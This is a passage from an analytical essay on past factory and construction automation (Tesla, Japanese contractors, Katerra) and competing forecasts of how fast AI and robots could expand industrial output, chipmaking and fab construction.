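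Musk's favourite example of failed automation at Tesla was a machine that laid fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. He said on the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that the machine, which used cameras, often misplaced the mats or failed to pick them up, and kept stopping the line. The engineers who kept it running cost far more than people placing the mats by hand would have. Tesla then tested a car without the mats, found it no noisier, and stopped fitting them.

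The larger problem was the main assembly line. Hundreds of closely packed robotic lifters brought parts to it, and they broke down too often. If 300 machines each work 99.9% of the time and any failure stops the line, the line runs 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). At 99% each, it runs 5% of the time. Engineers can reduce these stoppages by storing parts between machines, as IBM did with wafers, but Tesla had left little room for this.

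Tesla quickly built another line in a tent outside, with a simpler layout like those used for its older cars, and reached 5,000 cars a week around the end of June. Tesla (2018) told shareholders in August that quality and cost were roughly the same on both lines. General assembly made up only about 3% of the cost of a car, not counting the parts, so even perfect automation there could have saved little. Stamping, welding, painting and battery pack assembly stayed highly automated, and Tesla said it planned to automate the rest again later.

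### Japan's building factories

Japan's large contractors started developing construction robots in the late 1970s because skilled workers were scarce and expensive. Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, counts more than 100 types by the 1990s, each for one job, such as spraying fireproofing or finishing concrete. The robots often worked quickly, but crews spent a long time setting them up and taking them down. They could not reach into narrow spaces, and people had to keep away from them, which held up other work.

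A robot that takes two hours to set up and works four times as fast as a person saves time only on jobs that would take the person more than two hours and 40 minutes. Most jobs on a building site are shorter than that or spread over many places.

From the mid-1980s the contractors tried to make the site suit the robots. They built a covered factory on top of each building, with automatic hoists, welding robots and a mechanism that raised the whole structure as each floor was finished. Architects simplified the layouts and connections so that machines could do the assembly. *Automated construction system for high-rise reinforced concrete buildings* (Wakisaka, Furuya and colleagues, 2000) describes one such system, which the contractor Obayashi first used on a 26-storey block of flats near Tokyo in 1995.

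These factories saved between 20% and 70% of the labour, depending on the task, and Obayashi's system needed only a quarter of the usual labour to erect a floor. The savings in time were smaller. Shimizu, another contractor, cut its construction period by about 15%. Obayashi claimed to save two to three months on a 20-storey building and six months on a 40-storey one, while a different system saved no time on an eight-storey building because setting up the factory took so long.

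Contractors used such systems at least 60 times, but Potter found no sign that any were still operating by 2021. One company calculated that its system would pay for itself after about eight buildings, or 20 years at best. Each building took months or years, so engineers had few chances to learn from their mistakes, and every trial was very expensive. Japan's property boom also ended in the early 1990s, which probably weakened the case for saving labour.

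Building a 30-storey office tower takes about half a million days of labour, much as it did years ago, according to CREtech's *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers*. That is about 2,000 people working for a year.

### Katerra

The American company Katerra, founded in 2015, took the opposite approach and moved construction into factories. Its co-founder Michael Marks had run an electronics manufacturer and wanted to mass-produce parts of buildings the same way. Construction Dive reports that Katerra spent more than $2 billion of investors' money before it filed for bankruptcy in 2021. Its factory in Spokane, Washington, sold for $50 million and its site in Tracy, California, for $21 million, together less than 4% of the money invested.

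Katerra tried to do almost everything itself. In 2018 it bought two architecture firms and a general contractor, and by the end it made windows and air conditioners and offered cleaning services, according to Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*. Its factories needed a steady flow of similar buildings, but developers wanted different ones and preferred subcontractors they already knew. An architect with experience of prefabricated housing told Construction Dive that companies often try to limit customers to a few standard flats, but that no one ever sticks to it. The pandemic then halted several projects.

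In *A History of Failed Dreams*, the construction historian Rabeneck puts Katerra in a long line of failed attempts to industrialise building. But prefabrication itself works. Pro Builder's *Katerra Received $2 Billion in Funding* cites a trade group with nearly 500 member companies, many of them successful for decades, and notes that the ventures that struggle tend to be those trying to replace the whole industry. Katerra's failure had more to do with its customers and spending than with machines. Datacenters are a better market for factory-made parts because one developer may order eight nearly identical buildings at once, as at Abilene.

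### Whether the past predicts much about AI

Engineers usually changed the work before they automated it successfully. IBM dropped cleaning steps, the chip industry agreed on a standard wafer carrier, and Tesla settled on one body frame. The Japanese contractors also redesigned their buildings but still gave up on automation, so redesign was not enough without volume. A fab can spread the cost of its transport system over millions of wafers, while a building factory had to recover its cost over eight buildings.

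Automating the last few steps was expensive, at least at Tesla, where a trivial part needed engineers around the clock. IBM left wafer alignment to an operator instead of automating it. These cases don't show that full automation always fails, because failures get more attention than successes such as the robots that have welded car bodies for decades.

Most of the machines in these cases followed fixed movements, so a robot could not detect that it was fitting the wrong part. AI should help robots catch such errors, and should help fix the kind of software problems that kept General Motors' plants at half capacity. Tesla's engineering chief, Doug Field, said in 2018 that software changes alone had often made the company's lines much faster. AI systems now write much of the world's new code.

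Robots that learn from examples have also begun to handle variation. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed that one type of model, trained further on each task, could fold laundry in real homes, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. Learning from their own attempts and from human corrections about halved the robots' failures, and more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. Laundry is comparable to Tesla's mats because both are soft and lie differently each time.

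The best evidence from a working factory at that time came from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Humanoid robots made by Figure placed sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture to within five millimetres. Over 11 months they loaded more than 90,000 parts for about 30,000 cars, and Figure reported accuracy above 99% per shift.

These are the companies' own figures, and the robots have probably improved since. But the BMW robots did one job and ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly a sixth of the hours in those months. At 99% accuracy, they would have misplaced up to 900 of the 90,000 parts. A worker can reseat a misplaced panel in a welding cell in seconds, but a misplaced seal inside an EUV machine could cause days of delay.

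If general-purpose robots become reliable, they should change the economics of building sites most. If the robot in the earlier example took ten minutes to set up instead of two hours, it would be worth using on any job that takes a person more than about 13 minutes. It could also move to another site when the building was finished, so its cost would be spread over several projects.

Robots could also learn faster than the Japanese contractors did, because a company running the same model on a thousand sites would collect as much data in a week as one site produces in years. But the company first has to sell a thousand robots, so they must already be good enough to earn back their cost, and they will still break down. In 2018 Musk complained about the cost of the people who repaired the robots, and that cost will fall only when robots can do much of the repair work themselves.

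## How much these steps slow AI-driven industrial growth

When General Motors and Tesla filled their plants with robots, they still bought most of their machines from other companies. If AI took over the work in every industry, those suppliers would speed up too, and the whole chain could grow faster. Forecasts range from a few extra percentage points of growth a year to an economy that doubles every year. Some cover a single industry over the next few years, while others cover a whole economy after a long rebuilding. They also differ in how they account for manual work, queues and permission.

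### A fab engineer's forecast

The Samsung engineer who doubts that fabs will accept humanoid robots has also estimated how much faster chipmaking capacity would grow if AI did all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer thinks capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year, compared with the 14% that SEMI, the industry association, expects. Capacity for chips of all kinds would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. The estimate covers the next two or three years and already allows for capable robots.

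Capacity doubles in a little over five years at 14% annual growth and in about four at 18.2%. After three years, advanced capacity would be at most 11% higher than without the AI.

The engineer expects AI to be useful. It could find the causes of low yield faster, train technicians, and cut three to six months from fab construction through better planning. But it could not speed up ASML's suppliers, the passage of wafers through the fab, or the hardening of concrete, and some equipment has to run for weeks before slowly developing faults appear.

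The engineer calls the 20% to 30% gain in growth from these obstacles a guess based on experience and reading. The engineer is 70% to 80% confident about which obstacles matter, but much less confident about what AI will be able to do. Evidence that would change the engineer's mind includes software that predicts yield without wafers, concrete that reaches full strength in hours, and ASML raising its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

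The 14% starting point may be too low. ASML's expansion plans, which don't depend on such an AI, would raise the industry's EUV printing capacity by about 31% a year until 2028. Chipmakers will use some of that capacity to print more layers per wafer. If EUV exposures per wafer grew by 10% a year, the machines could still support about 19% more wafers each year. That is more than the engineer forecasts even with AI, so strong demand alone may raise growth as much as the engineer expects AI to.

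### How fast machines could make more machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asked in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

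The result is the maximum growth rate, the rate at which the economy's machines and buildings could reproduce themselves if people consumed nothing. Imagine an economy with only one kind of factory, which makes everything, including more factories. For each dollar of goods it makes in a year, it uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, spends 10 cents on replacing worn-out equipment, and needs 70 cents' worth of buildings and machines. It has 40 cents left to invest, so

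maximum growth rate = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.57 a year

The new factories immediately start producing more factories, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is then ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, or about 15 months here.

Binder made the same calculation for 398 industries at once. An economy grows fastest only with a particular mix of industries, so the calculation also gives that mix. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most consumer goods and services would drop out.

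Robots and computing are cheap in this economy. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server with eight AI chips does the work of about 130 people. He then adds the other costs one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, equipment used as now | Growth rate, round-the-clock use | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 14 or 10 |
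| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 15 or 11 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 16 or 12 |
| Plus delays before new equipment and buildings are useful | 0.45 | 0.59 | 18 or 14 |
| Plus some consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 36 or 26 |

Round-the-clock use includes time for maintenance and cooling. The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder counts only about half of a building's construction time as delay, because crews use the materials gradually and the last ones sit idle for almost no time.

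Energy limits growth more than metals do. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but an economy that quadrupled its factories and machines would use up most of the world's oil. At the costs expected in 2030, an economy that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79. Binder accepts that four hours of storage would not last the night, so the true rate for solar is lower.

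### What delays do to growth

Delays cost more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. Equipment that starts work today was paid for some time ago, out of a smaller economy. If the delay is L years and r is the growth rate without any delay, then in the one-factory economy

growth rate = r × exp(−growth rate × L)

With r at 0.79 and a delay of six months, the growth rate comes to about 0.59, close to what Binder's full calculation gives.

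Suppose a fab takes 30 months to build and 18 months to ramp up. Half of the construction time counts as delay, and so does the whole ramp, because by then everything is in place but producing little. The total delay is 33 months. By the same formula, an economy in which all buildings and machines had this delay would grow at 0.32 a year and double in 26 months instead of 11. It would still grow many times faster than any economy does today.

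Binder's delays leave out two of the longest waits in building datacenters. He counts the few months it takes to make a transformer but not the years a customer spends in the queue, and in his faster scenarios he assumes that permits take no time. Leaving out queues makes sense after a decade of growth, when the economy would have built enough transformer factories, but much less so in the first few years.

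### The first doubling is slower

Today's economy produces plenty of services and consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines, so it is far from the mix that grows fastest. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary of the series for general readers, Binder (2026) estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Power takes longest among the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it produces. Machinery and metals start from such a small base that they could double within months.

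The exact doubling times depend on delays and saving. If people invested half of all output and new equipment took six months to become useful, energy output would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If they invested 30% and the delay was a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Without delays, and with nobody consuming more than today, it would take 2.4 years.

These are probably best cases, because the calculation assumes that a single planner directs all investment and starts on the day full automation becomes possible. Real investors would hesitate, and other buyers would already have reserved some of the first equipment they wanted. GE Vernova is taking gas turbine reservations for 2031, so an economy trying to double its electricity in four years would need to expand the turbine factories first or do without the turbines.

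Growth could also be faster once the economy changes its methods. Factories without workers don't need offices, car parks or payroll departments. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner, and old production methods that used more labour and less machinery would become attractive again. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He thinks solar equipment designed to last a single year could eventually reproduce itself within weeks, though complicated products such as robots and chips might slow the rest of the economy.

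A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder writes that predictions of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". His tables can't show whether it will happen, because they describe what factories buy, not what robots can learn to do.

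### People working under AI direction

Binder starts with full automation. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they present as a rough research note, describes how an economy might get there.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People could wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch their work and tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They estimate that better organisation would triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average one, and that office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten. In a forum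 version of the note, also called *The Industrial Explosion*, they suggest that this could happen within a few years.

The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, since top firms do well partly because they hire the best workers. Top firms also tend to have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. A fab technician who worked twice as fast would still have to wait for the pumps. Electrical work in datacenters looks more promising because a shortage of skilled workers often limits how fast it gets done, though most new workers would still need years to learn the trade.

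In the second stage, robots run factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They reach this figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced about $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of factories and machines it owned, so it could replace its own equipment in about two years. They expect AI management to shorten this to a year or less.
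- A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because someone also has to build the robot factories, then halve it because AI would do the office work involved in making robots.

The agreement between this estimate and Binder's is weaker support than it looks, because Binder suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on Binder's series.

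The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of such machines might eventually double in days, because small objects are quicker to make and fruit fly populations can double that fast. Nobody knows how to build these machines, and this stage won't affect the next generation of fabs.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

Binder's calculation includes little about chips in particular. One reader commented that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doing so every year with current technology could be difficult. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that producing more of them would make up for long lead times. The reader was not persuaded, and thought the answer depended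 on whether a huge increase in spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry. The reader added that chips might become the limit only after several doublings.

A fabrication step that accounts for a small share of spending can still slow growth a great deal. If the economy doubled every year while EUV printing capacity grew by 31% a year, then after four years the economy would be 16 times as large and printing capacity only about three times as large. There would be less than a fifth as much advanced printing capacity per unit of output as there is today.

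That might be enough, depending on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that each server does the work of 130 people and uses 12 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt datacenter would do the work of nearly 11 million people. American companies are expected to finish about 10 gigawatts in 2026. That single year's construction would replace more than 100 million workers, and advanced chips would hardly be a limit. But the number of workers per server rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, the same datacenters would replace only about a million people.

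Binder tested a case in which robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing. The maximum growth rate at round-the-clock use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, so the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 11. But this case raises the price of chips and does not slow their production. The model may also understate how much equipment chipmaking needs. Its equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries, so a leading-edge fab gets the same ratio of equipment to output as an ordinary electronics factory. Binder says he did not look into chips in detail and may have missed a problem hidden inside a larger sector.

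Another reader asked whether the worry applied to all chips or only the most advanced ones. The distinction helps Binder's case, because the chips that control a robot's motors don't need EUV. The chips that run the AI are harder to replace with older types, which use more power for the same work.

A shortage of skilled workers may also limit chip production. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect this shortage to keep manufacturing capacity from supplying more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034, whereas the Samsung engineer thinks technicians are quick to train. But at the speed Binder assumes for a current server, reaching that ceiling would take about a trillion servers running for a year, so it leaves room for far more growth than either the engineer or ASML expects.

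### Weak links

Some economists forecast much slower growth for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a set of tasks that all have to go well. Cheap computers don't help a factory that lacks a part, and total output depends most on the tasks the economy does worst, which they call weak links.

Automation still matters a lot in Jones and Tonetti's account. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gains from automating a task increase each year. In an earlier version of their paper, they calculated that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost essentially all their productivity growth up to 2023. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the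 two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. An infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The calculation follows Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time, so output rises to at most 1 / (1 − 0.02), or about 1.02 times its current level. By the same formula, an unlimited supply of a task with a 30% share would raise output by at most 43%. The formula applies when other inputs can replace a task only to a limited degree (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

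Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that this means output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In the economists' fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Much of this dispute is therefore about when automation will happen rather than how weak links work.

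Binder answers the weak-link argument by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could all move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. This works for tasks that anyone can learn quickly, but an accountant who loses a job to AI can't wire switchgear next month. It also assumes that the remaining task is limited by a shortage of workers. More workers wouldn't shorten the three months a wafer spends in the fab or persuade a county to rezone farmland.

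Not all economists agree with Jones. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, and that automating only research might not.

### Where the forecasts part

Stated as doubling times, the forecasts look like this:

| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer, with AI | Advanced chip capacity over two to three years | 17–18% | 4–4.5 years |
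| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | The economy in 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor | The economy in 2040 | At least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| Binder, with delays and consumption | Physical output after full automation | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots that make robots | About 100% | 1 year |

The Samsung engineer and Binder disagree less about the next few years than their conclusions suggest. Binder calculates that energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, or 17.5% a year, which is in the middle of the engineer's range for advanced chips. The engineer's estimate covers only the first two or three years. By the end of that period, in Binder's calculation, the economy has begun to build the factories that speed up growth, and the second doubling averages 35% a year.

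Binder and the engineer disagree about whether a supplier such as ASML or Zeiss can grow like any other business once labour is plentiful. In the economy Binder describes, robots build the assembly halls, measuring instruments and polishing machines, so output rises with investment. The engineer assumes these suppliers will expand slowly however much intelligence or money they have. ASML's recent plans somewhat support Binder's view, because its capacity is rising by about 30% a year with ordinary workers, and its chief executive is looking for ways to exceed that. But nobody has yet doubled the output of EUV machines in a year, and Binder's scenario requires growth close to that.

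Jones and Binder also measure different things. Jones forecasts GDP, which values goods at their prices, so a product counts for less when machines make it very cheap, as happened with computers. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. A country could therefore double its steel and electricity output every two years while its measured GDP grew much more slowly. Binder's measure is more useful for estimating how quickly chips and datacenters can multiply.

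Most of these forecasts leave out regulatory approval. Binder expects regulations to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and the work would move to whichever state or country allowed it. Some datacenter developers have already moved planned projects to nearby sites, but moving a leading-edge fab is harder, as TSMC found in Arizona.

### What limits AI computing now

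Opinions on the current limit have shifted within the year. TBPN Digest's *Chips or Energy* (2026), a summary of a February talk show, ranked chips first and the supply of ASML's machines behind them. It is not a careful source, because it gives the price of an EUV machine as $350 million, which is about the price of the newest High NA type. It also says that TSMC's first Arizona fab had not reached volume production in 2025, though TSMC says it did so in late 2024. By August, Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, described chip capacity as speeding up and power and permits as the harder limits.

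Evidence from companies suggests that advanced chips and datacenter capacity are both scarce. ASML says it can't fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and SynMax expected only about a third of the datacenter capacity announced for 2026 to open on time. Power probably decides whether a particular site opens this year, but a developer who can't get a large turbine can buy engines, fuel cells or batteries for much less than idle servers would cost. A chipmaker that can't get an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier. The supply of advanced chips therefore looks like the harder limit for the industry as a whole over the next few years, unless local refusals to allow datacenters spread much further.

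### A worked example

An illustrative timeline for one new American fab shows how much each kind of limit matters. Its totals come from the ranges given earlier, which are up to a year for approvals, two to three years for building and one to two years for the ramp. The split between thinking, manual work, waiting and permission is a guess, and the example assumes the steps happen one after another.

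| Stage (months) | Thinking | Manual work | Waiting | Permission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Building and tool installation | 3 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Ramp | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 11 | 23 | 15 | 8 | 57 |

The thinking work consists of design, planning, paperwork and fault analysis. Other steps require waiting for concrete to cure, for pipes to be flushed and, above all, for wafers to move through the fab.

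If AI made all the thinking ten times faster, the 11 months it takes would shrink to about one, and the fab would reach full output after 47 months instead of 57. By Amdahl's law, that is a speed-up of 1.21 times, and instant thinking would raise it only to 1.24. In the building stage, AI would save not quite three months, just below the engineer's estimate of three to six.

Robots or extra crews working day and night might do the manual work three times as fast. Priority wafer lots and quicker tests might halve waiting times. A government that wanted the fab badly enough might cut permitting time to a quarter of its current length.

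| Change | Alone (months) | Speed-up | Together with those above (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking 10 times faster | 47 | 1.21 | 47 | 1.21 |
| Manual work 3 times faster | 42 | 1.37 | 32 | 1.79 |
| Waiting halved | 50 | 1.15 | 24 | 2.35 |
| Permission cut to a quarter | 51 | 1.12 | 18 | 3.12 |

Of the individual changes, speeding up manual work helps most, because building a fab is mainly a very large construction job. Faster permitting saves six months whether it comes before or after the other changes. That makes construction 12% faster for the original fab, but 33% faster once everything else has sped up. If a country gets robots before it reforms its permits, permitting will therefore take up a larger share of the time needed to build a fab than it does now.

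With all four changes, the fab would take a year and a half. That would be extraordinarily fast, though Taiwan already puts up the building alone in about that time. A different guess at how the time is split would change the ranking of the remedies. If the ramp took two years and the building only two, waiting would matter nearly as much as manual work.

### One fab faster, or many at once

In the long run, the number of fabs that open each year depends on how many are started each year. A chipmaker that starts one fab a year opens one a year whether each takes 57 months or 18, though it has nearly five in progress at any time in the first case and one or two in the second. Shortening the schedule gives a one-time gain, when about three fabs open earlier than they would have. To open four a year, the chipmaker has to start four a year, and on the longer schedule the first four would open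 after 57 months.

Building fabs faster leaves a company with less money tied up in unfinished ones, so it can start more. A shorter schedule also lowers the risk from a slump, as it would for a turbine factory.

The formula for delays allows a comparison between shortening the schedule and making equipment more productive. With a fab-like delay of 33 months, the one-factory economy grew at 0.32 a year. The four changes in the example would cut the delay by about two thirds, to about 12 months counted in the same way, and raise growth by about half, to 0.49. If the delay stayed at 33 months but each dollar of equipment produced twice as much new equipment, growth would rise to 0.45. Both remedies would raise growth by a smaller proportion than they would speed up a single project or raise a single factory's output.

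ASML's output of EUV machines also limits how many advanced-chip fabs can usefully start each year. A fab making 100,000 wafers a month needs about 24 of these machines, so ASML's 2026 capacity would equip fewer than three such fabs, and its hoped-for 2028 capacity would equip between four and five. If faster construction by robots let chipmakers build more fabs than that, some of the new cleanrooms would stand empty until the machines arrived.
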